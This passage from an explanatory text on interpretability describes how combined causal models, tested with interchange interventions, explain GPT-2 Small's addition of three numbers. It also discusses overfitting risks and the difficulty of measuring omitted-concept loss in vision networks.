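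Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, take this further by using several concept models at once. They trained the language model GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Then they used DAS to test what each layer had computed:

- In the first four layers, swaps could replace each number separately, so the model had not added anything yet.
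- In the middle layers, no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't see the third number while processing the second.
- By the last layer, only the total remained.

One concept model had a single variable, the total, and fitted perfectly in every layer. This success is trivial because the total is just the answer, and a concept model that leaves out the steps in between can easily get a perfect score.

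Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the concept model depend on the input. The combined model may add the first two numbers first for some inputs and the last two first for others. For the remaining inputs, it specifies no intermediate steps. They measure an explanation's strength by the number of inputs for which it specifies intermediate steps, and its faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. Covering more inputs generally lowers the accuracy. On this task and a task with logical formulas, combined models covered more inputs than single models at every level of accuracy.

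The same approach could help with vision networks, which may well process a large object in the foreground differently from a small one that is partly hidden. But the approach makes overfitting easier, because an experimenter who assigns images to concept models after seeing which swaps succeed can make almost any collection of models look good. The assignment should follow a rule that also works for new images, and "unexplained" images should count as part of what is lost.

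### The loss on natural photographs

No one seems to have measured the full loss for a network trained on natural photographs, although such a measurement may exist outside the work covered here. It would require comparing the network's complete output probabilities with a concept model's predictions after swaps, and separating the difference caused by merging from that caused by omission. The comparison with CLIP uses photographs but covers only the final match between image and label. The drawn objects allowed a more thorough check because the experimenters knew every object's shape, colour and texture.

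The loss from omitting concepts is hard to measure directly because photographs don't come with a complete list of concepts, and nobody can label a feature that has no name. Researchers can estimate this loss as the variation in the output that remains after they account for every concept they can think of. But that remainder also includes labeling errors and differences within each concept, such as between wide and narrow stripes.
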